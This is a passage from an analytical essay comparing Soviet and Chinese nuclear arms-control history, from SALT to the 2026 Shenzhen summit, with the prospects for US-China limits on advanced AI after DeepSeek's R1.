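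The leverage argument fits this case well. Nixon had asked Congress to fund an American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system largely as a bargaining chip, and Moscow became keen to limit ABMs once it faced a technologically advanced American system. But the Senate had approved the money in August 1969 by a single vote. Nixon also needed a diplomatic success, because the war in Vietnam was going badly and was turning voters against military spending. Washington could not be sure of matching the Soviet build-up with new weapons, so it had its own reasons to want a ceiling on both sides' arsenals.

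Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country two missile-defence sites. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years at unequal levels. The United States could have 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union 1,618. At sea the limits were 656 and 740, and they could rise to 710 and 950 if the countries scrapped older launchers in exchange. The limits covered launchers still under construction, so the Soviet Union could finish about 300 more than it had at the end of 1972.

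The Interim Agreement allowed Moscow more missiles than Washington, but Moscow was far from parity in warheads, arguably the more important measure. The United States had begun to fit its missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets, and the agreement did not restrict them. By the counts in the table, the American lead grew from about 3,000 warheads in 1969 to 6,700 in 1974. The Defense Department's published figures were lower but also show the lead growing.

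This may have helped the agreement, because Soviet leaders could point to launchers and American leaders to warheads and technology, so neither had to admit to being second. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) finds that neither superpower wanted to be in an "inferior" position and that both sought an advantage. The unequal launcher limits still caused trouble in Washington because the United States appeared to be accepting inferiority, even though it led in warheads by three to one. Senator Henry Jackson accused Nixon of giving away too much, and Congress asked that any future treaty give the United States limits no lower than the Soviet Union's.

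### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok and in SALT II

President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal numbers at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have 2,400 missiles and long-range bombers, and up to 1,320 of them could carry multiple warheads. Brezhnev dropped the Soviet demand to count American nuclear aircraft stationed in Europe. His military objected, and Sokov recalls the confrontation as one of several crises through which Brezhnev had to steer his policy. Even with equal limits, the agreement caused Brezhnev political trouble at home, at least with the generals, but he had staked his reputation on agreement with Washington and was able to withstand it.

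The timing of the limit on missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) supports the parity claim better than the familiar story about missile numbers does. In 1972 only the United States had deployed MIRVs, and the two sides agreed no limit on them because the United States wanted to protect its lead. The Soviet Union deployed its first in 1974 and accepted a ceiling the same year. The United States was on course for a little over 1,000 MIRV launchers, but the Soviet Union had hardly any and could build for years before reaching the limit. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), it was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. MIRVs thus helped the Soviet Union close the gap with the United States.

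Moscow resisted more demanding terms, and in March 1977 it rejected President Carter's proposal for much deeper cuts. SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, kept the ceiling of 2,400 launchers at first but lowered it to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap between 250 and 300 launchers, a real but modest reduction. The Senate never voted on the treaty because Carter asked it to stop considering it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both countries still mostly kept to the limits for several years.

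### How much did parity explain?

The Soviet record resembles one line of the worked example above, in which the domestic burden of limits stays constant and limits are hardest to accept during catch-up. Moscow accepted limits in 1963, when it was far behind, resisted them in 1967, while it was catching up, and accepted them again in 1972. The 1963 decision is hard to reconcile with the confidence argument, and the 1972 decision with the expectations argument.

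The pattern is less clear than this suggests, because Washington asked for different things each time. The 1963 agreements set up an emergency teletype link and banned certain kinds of nuclear test. In 1967 Washington sought limits on a weapon Moscow was counting on. The 1972 ceilings on offensive weapons were higher than the forces Moscow already had.

Moscow also accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, before it had caught up with Washington. China's first nuclear test in 1964 had alarmed both superpowers, and further signs that India might follow pushed them to compromise. In late 1966 Moscow stopped demanding that the treaty explicitly forbid NATO's arrangements for sharing American weapons. The superpowers gave up little, since the burden fell mostly on countries without the bomb. Those countries had to accept an inferior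 status, and Cameron describes how a vague promise of eventual disarmament helped them defend this at home as a policy of peace.

The Soviet case supports a narrower claim than the usual one. A lagging superpower can accept rules that reduce a shared danger or mainly restrain others, but Moscow accepted ceilings on its own main weapons only after it had built them. It also cared about being treated as an equal. In Sokov's account, Soviet leaders saw détente, the easing of relations between the blocs in the 1970s, as their main rival's formal recognition of their superpower status.

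Other changes happened at the same time. The United States was overstretched in Vietnam and had begun courting China, which gave Moscow a reason to keep on good terms with Washington. Both superpowers also faced restless allies and publics tired of paying for the Cold War. Cameron thinks arms control was mainly a way of containing such challenges to the two countries' dominance. With only one case, nobody can separate the effects of these changes from the effect of parity. It is hard to believe Moscow would have signed the Interim Agreement if it had only 788 missiles, but it might not have signed with 2,000 either if Nixon had never gone to Beijing.

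The Soviet case is only a weak test of the expectations argument. Brezhnev had to manage the Politburo and the military, but censorship kept the public out of most of the debate, and the Soviet Union had no equivalent of China's online nationalists following the missile balance.

### What Moscow did with its new status

The Soviet Union remained ambitious abroad after reaching parity. It backed Cuban troops in Angola from 1975 and in Ethiopia from 1977, and then invaded Afghanistan. Sokov writes that Soviet leaders saw détente as another form of class struggle and American retrenchment as a chance to expand their influence. Many Americans refused to accept this shift of the competition to poorer countries, and by the 1980s Washington was on the offensive again.

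In Europe, parity had the opposite effect. Cameron points out that Moscow signed agreements on Berlin and on Germany's borders, when it could have used its new strength to reopen the Berlin dispute, the most dangerous of the early Cold War. Parity was also not obviously the reason Soviet advisers went to Africa. The collapse of Portugal's empire had left a civil war in Angola, and the American defeat in Vietnam made intervention look safer. In Afghanistan, Moscow was trying to rescue a failing communist government on its own border.

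The Senate never ratified SALT II because of the Soviet war in Afghanistan, which had nothing to do with missile ceilings. According to the Wilson Center's *The 1972 Moscow Summit*, arms control had come to a halt by the end of the decade. Sokov is more optimistic and thinks arms control held up better than détente because it tried to make the rivalry safer, not to end it. When the Reagan administration tried to pause the talks in the early 1980s, opposition forced it to resume them.

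If Beijing followed the Soviet example, it might accept AI limits as an equal while becoming bolder elsewhere. An American president would then have to defend the agreement at home during a crisis over Taiwan or the South China Sea.

### The Chinese reading

Americans who cite SALT to encourage China often find that their listeners know what happened to the Soviet Union afterwards. Mark Beall visited China in late April 2026 to discuss the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI. When he remarked that the superpowers needed more than a decade after the Cuban crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, he heard the reply quoted earlier, that such coordination "did not end well for the Soviet Union". *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes the six-day trip, which included talks at Fudan University in Shanghai and at a forum in Beijing, as well as many private meetings.

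Beall's article in Townhall does not identify the speaker, and the remark would mean more from a Communist Party adviser than from the head of an AI laboratory. The remark matches what McGuire says military strategists believe, that arms control concessions hastened the Soviet decline, but he doesn't name the strategists either. Two second-hand reports from Americans can't show how widely Chinese officials hold this view.

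Soviet warheads increased from about 2,550 to 6,700 between SALT I and SALT II, so the view that arms concessions ruined the Soviet Union is mostly wrong about the 1970s. The large cuts came later, in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991. START I was the first agreement with major cuts in both launchers and warheads, and *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) notes that most historians still see it as an advance for stability. By then the Soviet economy was failing, and it seems much more likely that this weakness led to the concessions than the reverse.

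Some American historians supply evidence for a better version of the Chinese argument. Cameron draws on John Maurer's finding that the Nixon administration used SALT to cap Soviet missiles while moving the competition into technology, where America was stronger. According to ChinaTalk's summary of Brands, American technical advances counted for more once treaties had limited the number of weapons. A Chinese negotiator who had read these histories would want to know what an AI agreement left unrestricted. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, would not stop American companies from using their far larger stock of chips to serve more users.

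This reading complicates the confidence argument. Americans cite the 1970s as proof that parity leads to agreement, but if Chinese officials remember the decade as the start of a process that ended with the Soviet collapse, reaching parity may not make them more willing to sign.

### An AI détente

Some writers want to repeat the process anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, proposes a new détente based on AI arms control. The United States and China would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the late 1960s.

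He accepts that Moscow was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, but thinks China should talk now because being behind exposes it to American pre-emption. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and warns that a frightened Beijing might try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories before America's lead grew. Fear may well give China a reason to negotiate. But the Soviet Union was also vulnerable during the American monopoly, and in 1946 it rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and went on to build its own bomb.

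Ferguson's proposal to stop the spread of dangerous models is better supported, because Moscow accepted a similar rule, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1968 while it was behind the United States. But the Soviet Union already had the bomb by then. If only American companies had Mythos-level models when the rules took effect, China would be joining as one of the countries barred from acquiring them. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models, so China would give up more under a ban on spreading them than the Soviet Union gave up under the treaty.

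Beall wants something narrower, which he calls a "competition floor". The two countries would compete without restraint on chips, models and markets, and Washington would tighten its export controls. They would coordinate only on the weaponization of AI and on systems that escape human control. For the May 2026 summit he asked for one sentence acknowledging shared risk and an official on each side to work on it. His proposal is closer to what Sokov means by arms control than to détente, and might survive a bad relationship better. But Beall asks so little of Beijing that its agreement would be almost no evidence of whether it would accept a cap.

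### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear negotiators could limit missiles because they could count them. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,527 operational land-based launchers on 1 October 1972, within about one percent of the year-end figure that historians use. Warheads were harder to count because satellite images don't show what is inside a missile. Norris and Cochran note that American intelligence was never certain how many warheads each Soviet MIRVed missile carried. SALT II got around this by counting a missile against the MIRV ceiling if any missile of its type had been tested with multiple warheads.

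AI capability has no countable unit like the missile launcher. CAISI and DeepSeek reached very different estimates of how far behind the same model was, and a laboratory can improve a model without building anything visible from space. Negotiators might count chips or data centres instead. The risk is that better algorithms could increase what a fixed number of chips can do, just as MIRVs multiplied warheads while the number of launchers barely changed.

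The economic incentives are also reversed. Kosygin complained at Glassboro that Soviet agencies kept asking him for more money for construction and development, and that he struggled to explain why he couldn't grant every request. A ceiling on missiles promised to free some money for those requests, which in the terms of the worked example reduced what Moscow had to give up. Limiting AI would add to what Beijing has to give up, because it could slow the growth that Beijing wants and take customers from its companies. Chinese leaders could therefore decide they would lose too much by agreeing to limits, even if they felt entirely equal to America.

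Nuclear parity was also stable. By 1972 each country could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, so a few hundred extra warheads changed little. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point, where further advances make little difference to the balance. A tie between the best Chinese and American models might last only until the next release, so neither government would have much reason to treat it as permanent.

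Finally, the SALT negotiators had more time than AI negotiators would. The first agreements took two and a half years, and the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs about four years after the United States. China's lag in AI is somewhere between four and eight months. China could catch up, fall behind and catch up again during a negotiation as long as SALT I, so a ceiling that looked fair when talks began might be irrelevant by the time it was signed.

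## China's growing nuclear arsenal and its terms for talks

The Soviet Union accepted ceilings on its main weapons only after it had built them. China's nuclear arsenal has always been far smaller than America's, but it has roughly tripled since 2020, and Washington has repeatedly asked Beijing to discuss limits during that time. If growing strength changes Beijing's answers even before it reaches parity, its responses since 2020 should show some sign of that.

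### From about 200 warheads to 620

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so every figure is an outsider's estimate. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, gives about 620 warheads, based on satellite images, official statements and footage of military parades. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) agrees with that figure. Kristensen and Korda's team estimated roughly 500 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* and 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*. A Federation of American Scientists overview, probably from 2006, gave some 200.

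| Date | Chinese warheads | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 150 to 360 | US Defense Intelligence Agency |
| About 2006 | some 200 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2020 | low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2022 | over 400 | Pentagon |
| 2023 | over 500 | Pentagon |
| January 2024 | roughly 500 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2024 | over 600 | Pentagon |
| March 2025 | about 600 | Kristensen and colleagues |
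| January 2026 | about 620 | SIPRI |
| July 2026 | about 620 | Kristensen and colleagues |

The Pentagon estimated that China had 600 warheads before independent analysts did, and they can reproduce its figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields in the north by January 2026.

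By SIPRI's count, the United States has about 3,700 usable warheads and Russia about 4,400. The American lead over China is therefore six to one, down from roughly eighteen to one in 2020. News reports often make the gap look wider. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) compares China's 600 warheads with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, a figure that includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The gap in weapons ready to fire is also wider, because China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. SIPRI counts 34 deployed Chinese warheads and 1,770 American ones. But China could have as many intercontinental missiles as either rival by about 2030, so whether it has caught up will depend on what one counts, as it did with the Soviet Union.

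The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which is still only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. China would have to add nearly 100 a year to reach that number, but independent estimates rose by only 20 over the past year. American forecasts have also been far too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads within ten years, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted only about 200. China is not close to parity in warheads, so this case is limited evidence of how it would act once it had caught up.

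### "The largest arsenals first"

Beijing has long said that it will not negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Two officials restated this on 16 October 2026. In Beijing, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's forces were on a completely different scale from the American and Russian ones, and that asking China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" was unfair, unreasonable and impossible (孟, *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*, 2026). In New York, disarmament ambassador Li Chijiang told a United Nations committee that the country with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions" (Xinhua, *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field*, 2026).

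China has changed its position on how deep the cuts must be before it joins talks. In 1982 it asked the two superpowers to halve their arsenals. When they began negotiating cuts of about that size later in the decade, Beijing stopped naming a figure and called for "drastic" reductions. The United States has since cut its stockpile by more than 80 percent, but China has kept the condition. In July 2020 the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department said China would gladly join talks if the Americans came down to its level, which would have required the United States to give up about 19 of every 20 warheads.

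Beijing's condition for talks looks like a polite refusal, because Beijing changes it whenever the other side comes close to meeting it. But Beijing ties its refusal to the relative size of the arsenals, and Mao's phrase "at this stage" implies that the answer could change as the sizes converge. A weaker country would take this position if the confidence argument is right, but so would a government that wanted to finish its build-up undisturbed.

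### The test ban of 1996

China has signed a serious nuclear limit before, when it was much further behind the United States. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. China conducted its last announced test, the 45th by the count in *Nuclear weapons of China*, on 29 July 1996 and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. The United States then had about 11,000 warheads, roughly fifty times as many as China, and had carried out more than 1,000 tests.

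The timing suggests that China waited to sign until it had the warhead designs it needed. Kristensen and colleagues write that its tests in the 1990s helped it develop the compact warhead that now arms its DF-31 missiles. The same design may let the older DF-5B carry several warheads instead of a single very large one, and could fit the newest land-based and submarine missiles. Much of the current expansion therefore uses designs China tested before it signed. NIPP, an American institute that favours a stronger US nuclear force, thinks Chinese designs were already more advanced by about 1990 than most Western analysts believed. If so, the last tests refined a capability China already had.

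But having enough explains why China could sign the test ban, not why it wanted to. The ban preserved a huge American advantage in test data, and China would probably need new explosions to develop a significantly different warhead. By 1996, however, China had other reasons to stop testing. The other four recognised nuclear powers had all stopped, France that January, so China would have been the only one still testing. They had also promised non-nuclear countries a test ban by the end of the year. Japan had already frozen most of its grant aid to Beijing over the 1995 tests. The treaty would also have restrained India, a neighbouring rival that had not yet built an open arsenal. The 1963 test ban had appealed to Khrushchev for a similar reason, as an obstacle to a West German bomb.

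China bargained hard over the terms. It dropped its demand for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions but obtained a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve an inspection on a country's territory. Both explanations are probably right. Completing the test series made it easier for China to sign, while isolation and India gave it reasons to do so. If China had failed to develop its compact warhead, it might well have held out longer.

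China also gave up less than it seems, because neither it nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which has never entered into force. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for larger ones. China called the accusation groundless. If the accusation is true, Beijing kept to the ban on large explosions, which anyone could detect, but broke it with a small test of the kind that is hardest to detect.

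### One meeting in 2023

American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, for the first time in almost five years, but did not meet again. Beijing suspended the talks in July 2024 because Washington had sold more weapons to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) quotes a Chinese official as saying the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for consultations.

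Beijing still cooperated in some ways. That September it notified the United States and France before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, though it didn't tell Japan or the Philippines, which were closer. In November Xi joined President Biden in the statement on human control of nuclear weapons. China gave up very little in taking these steps and did not have to reveal anything about its arsenal.

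Pressure for talks grew after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. President Trump said he wanted a better agreement that included China. In May, Xi and Vladimir Putin condemned American nuclear policy as irresponsible at a summit in Beijing, Gulf Today (2026) reported. While Beijing was publicly ruling out negotiations, Chinese and American officials met quietly at international gatherings to discuss the testing accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

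### What the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way meeting between leaders of their countries. Only the last of the four points in their joint declaration concerns nuclear weapons. That point is two sentences long in Xinhua's version, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The White House released the declaration as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

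The declaration's first sentence dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it. China endorsed it in January 2022 along with the other four recognised nuclear powers. The second sentence is new for this group of countries, but it doesn't mention limits or reductions, and the declaration gives no date for the dialogue. Shortly before the summit, Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to begin such talks, would be a significant outcome. The declaration includes the commitment, but no directives have appeared yet.

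Xi's own remarks went a little further on managing crises. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), he called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, and said the world should completely ban nuclear weapons and destroy them "over time". The Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat the position that the United States and Russia must cut first.

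This is easy to overinterpret, because Xi was hosting a ceremony and his Foreign Ministry had called Chinese participation in disarmament talks impossible only five weeks earlier. Trump also gave evidence that China's condition still stands. He told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building, the reply was "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?", a cut he called "a hard thing" for him to do. But the dialogue doesn't require Beijing to drop its condition, which concerns negotiations on the size of arsenals. China attended the 2023 talks without dropping it.

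The cut of 2,000 warheads that Trump described would leave the United States with about 1,700, still nearly three times China's present total. If a Chinese official seriously proposed this, Beijing is asking for much less than it did in 2020, when it wanted the Americans to come down to China's level. Trump's retelling is the only evidence for the offer, though, and he may have been paraphrasing a debating point. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Had 'Robust Discussion' on Nuclear Non-Proliferation at APEC Summit* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had discussed containing the growth of nuclear weapons in detail, but no Chinese official has confirmed a figure.

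### Did a larger arsenal change the answer?

| Date | US warheads for each Chinese one | Proposal | Beijing's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | about 50 | Ban on nuclear tests | Signed |
| July 2020 | about 18 | Three-way talks on limits | Refused unless America cut to China's level |
| November 2023 | about 7 | Arms control talks | Met once |
| July 2024 | about 7 | Further talks | Suspended them over Taiwan |
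| November 2026 | about 6 | Talks on limits and risks | Agreed to discuss risks |

The growth of China's arsenal has not clearly changed Beijing's willingness to accept limits on its warheads. It has refused such limits whatever the arsenal's size. Its willingness to talk has changed, but too quickly for the arsenal to be the cause. Between November 2023 and July 2024, Beijing went from attending talks to suspending them, while the balance of warheads hardly moved. Beijing has arguably become somewhat more willing since 2020 to join talks that demand little of it, but two examples and one interruption are weak evidence of a trend.

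The confidence argument correctly predicts refusal while China is far from parity, but it doesn't easily explain why a much weaker China signed the test ban treaty in 1996. The leverage argument fits that case better, since China made its largest concession when the American lead was widest. But the treaty came out of an international campaign in which American superiority played little part, and an enormous American lead over the next quarter-century did not bring Beijing to negotiate on weapon numbers. The expectations argument predicts that refusal would harden as the arsenal grew, and there is little sign of that. The argument may not apply here, because the Chinese government has barely acknowledged the new silos. It shows off missiles at parades but gives the public no running score comparable to the rankings of AI models. Beijing refuses limits anyway, so its refusal evidently doesn't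 depend on public expectations.

How much Beijing would have to give up has probably mattered more. China reportedly stopped producing plutonium for weapons in the 1980s, so a ban on making more would have affected it little in 1996. Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing material could support about 1,000 warheads and that a much larger force would need new production, so the same ban would now stop the build-up partway.

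### Missile defence, secrecy and Taiwan

American missile defence gives China a military reason to build more nuclear weapons. China promises to use them only in retaliation, so it needs enough missiles to survive a first strike and then get past the interceptors. If an attacker destroyed 90 percent of 300 missiles, 30 would survive, and a shield that stopped 90 percent of those would let three through. The Trump administration's planned Golden Dome system, at an estimated $1.2 trillion, makes this worry more serious. Golden Dome cannot have started the build-up, because China was digging its silo fields years before Trump announced the project, though the United States had already dropped its treaty limits on missile defence in 2002. If defence were the main obstacle, Beijing would probably also ask for limits on interceptors, but in Trump's account it asked for fewer warheads. This explanation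 has no close counterpart in AI, because no country relies on a surviving reserve of models to deter an attack.

Secrecy can protect a small force in a similar way. If an attacker can find all 20 missiles and destroys nine in ten of those it finds, two survive on average. If it can find only half, eleven survive. Inspections would remove that protection, so a country with few missiles has good reason to refuse them and should become more open as its arsenal grows. The evidence for this is mixed at best. China gave notice of its 2024 missile test, but it has not reported its stocks of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017, so it became more secretive about plutonium during its fastest expansion. The closest parallel in AI is the wish to hide smuggled chips or a chip shortage.

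The nuclear scholar Tong Zhao thinks that Chinese leaders expanded the arsenal largely because they believed perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and that they wanted to undermine American "confidence in its overall dominance", as Semafor summarises his essay. If he is right, a freeze would require Beijing to stop the build-up before it has achieved its purpose. The same belief could easily shape AI policy, and would make Beijing less receptive to offers from an America that is visibly ahead. But Zhao also says that the nuclear strategy is a mystery even to many top Chinese officials, so confident claims about its motives deserve some suspicion. The Shenzhen summit also complicates his account, because ceremony may provide some of what the build-up was meant to achieve. Xi was treated there as an equal, as host and as leader of one of the "main victors of World War II",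 although China has a sixth of America's warheads.

Taiwan is the best explanation for the timing of the suspension. Feng, Newsweek's China editor, argues that Beijing offers and withdraws talks to change American policy. Later events are consistent with this. Trump had left a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan unapproved for most of 2026, and Beijing agreed to a new dialogue in November. But trade and a run of friendly summits could explain that agreement equally well, and Taiwan doesn't explain why China refused limits before 2024.

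This explanation applies to AI almost unchanged. Beijing could suspend an AI dialogue after an arms sale just as easily, whatever the capability gap, and would lose little by doing so. An American government would then struggle to tell whether China objected to AI limits or to something else. Such retaliation need not close every channel, since Xi agreed to the 2024 statement on human control four months after his government broke off the arms control talks.

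Beijing could also reuse its demand that the largest arsenals shrink first in AI talks. If Washington proposed a ceiling on computing power, Chinese negotiators could cite McGuire's estimate that American companies produce about fifty times as much as Chinese companies, and ask for American cuts before China accepted any limit. That demand would be harder to defend in talks about AI models, because China trails by only months and its own state media describe the two countries as nearly level.

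## Chinese policy before and after DeepSeek, 2024 to 2025

China's nuclear arsenal grew over years, so any effect on Beijing's answers would have been gradual, but Chinese confidence in AI jumped within about a week. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek said it had spent a fraction of what American companies spend. A week later, technology and energy companies lost about $1 trillion in market value, according to Hurel's *DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's app replaced ChatGPT at the top of the American App Store.

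The gap probably changed less than the reaction suggests. OpenAI had shown an early version of o1 in September 2024 and announced a stronger successor, o3, in December, so with R1 DeepSeek was roughly four months behind OpenAI on one kind of model. DeepSeek had also bought 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before Washington banned their sale to China, as Wong notes in *DeepSeek success shouldn't be seen as a win for China*. Perceptions changed much more. Zhang Yaqin, for example, estimated that the breakthrough cut China's lag from years to months. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan write that the success seemed to surprise China's leaders and gave them new confidence. If confidence affects what Beijing will concede, its conduct in 2025 should differ from its conduct in 2024.

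### The Geneva talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks the previous November at Woodside, California. In the usual American account, which Singer and McGuire share, American technical experts met Chinese diplomats who were preoccupied with export controls. According to this account, China knew it was behind and cared more about catching up than about safety.

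Beijing sent diplomats to the talks, but also the agencies that would have to carry out a safety agreement. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the economic planning agency in the Chinese delegation. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. The Americans may still have described the people in the room correctly, since ministries can send generalists and Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

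Chinese accounts confirm that the Chinese delegates complained about export controls. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government republished, calls the talks professional and constructive. It reports that the delegates set out their "solemn position" on American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quotes Chinese scholars who blame Washington for the lack of progress. One of them, Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University, argues that the delegates raised the restrictions because AI could benefit everyone only if relations were stable. In this version, the complaint was relevant to safety because the United States couldn't expect China to cooperate while restricting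 its technology.

An American official had ruled out that discussion before the talks, telling reporters that policies protecting technology were not open to negotiation (South China Morning Post, 2024). The same official said that Washington would raise its concerns about how China used AI, and it did. In the statements reported in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, each government complained about the other. American officials had also said beforehand that they expected no concrete agreement.

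Ryan Hass, a former White House official who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, has a simpler explanation for the stalemate. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, because the two sides had never agreed on an agenda. Poor preparation would produce the same stalemate whether China was ahead or behind in AI.

The Geneva talks are therefore weaker evidence of Chinese resistance than Americans often suggest. Neither government has published a specific American request that Beijing turned down. The talks do show that Beijing linked AI safety to chip access while it was behind, and later proposals to trade one for the other start from that link. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), Biden's national security adviser, concedes that the meeting had no significant results but says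 the two sides identified risks that needed more work. They didn't do that work together, at least officially. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua University scholar who takes part in unofficial talks with Americans, pointed out in August 2026 that the governments had held no further AI dialogue for more than two years.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, Washington did get something it had asked for. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". The account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), contains the same words.

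The sentence required very little of Beijing. It does not provide for inspections, and it leaves both militaries free to use AI to detect an attack or to advise the person who decides how to respond. National security adviser Jake Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent danger of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He presented the statement as a basic principle on which the two countries could build (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

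Even so, the agreement took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan says Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) mentions that China had reportedly been reluctant for months to discuss nuclear arms at all. During that period, Beijing had suspended the arms control talks because of Taiwan.

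A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to endorse a Seoul conference declaration with a similar provision, and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now. China's position in AI hardly moved in the two months between the Seoul conference, in September 2024, and Lima, so technological progress probably doesn't explain why Beijing changed its answer.

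The setting is a more likely explanation. The Seoul declaration was a long text on military AI that dozens of countries had endorsed, while in Lima Xi agreed to one sentence with one other president. According to the Chinese account in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, he told Biden that the two countries should treat each other as equals and that neither should suppress the other from a "position of strength". The Foreign Ministry made a point of saying that Xi had met Biden "upon request". If Beijing mainly wants to be treated as an equal, it can get that at a summit long before Chinese laboratories catch up. Trump had also won the American election eleven days earlier, so Beijing may have wanted to put one agreement that required little of China on record before Biden left office, though no Chinese official has said so.

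Earlier commitments required about as little of China. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk at a British summit in November 2023. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, observes that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories and that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making. In May 2024 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, became the first Chinese developer to sign a set of voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. That July the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety in the blueprint for economic and social policy that they issue about every five years. They listed it near food safety and biosecurity, so they apparently had large threats to the public in mind as well as politically sensitive chatbot output. China still considered itself far behind in AI throughout this period.

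### "National destiny"

R1 quickly became a source of patriotic pride. Feng Ji, who created the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called it a "national destiny-level" achievement, using the word *guoyun*, the fortune of the state, a term once associated with dynasties and omens. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and Destiny* traces how the term spread across Chinese social media as people asked whether the country's long-awaited rise had arrived. The Star's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng gets hero's welcome* (2025) describes Liang as a low-profile entrepreneur. When he went home to his village in Guangdong for the Lunar New Year, residents hung a red banner calling him their "hometown pride", and tourists followed.

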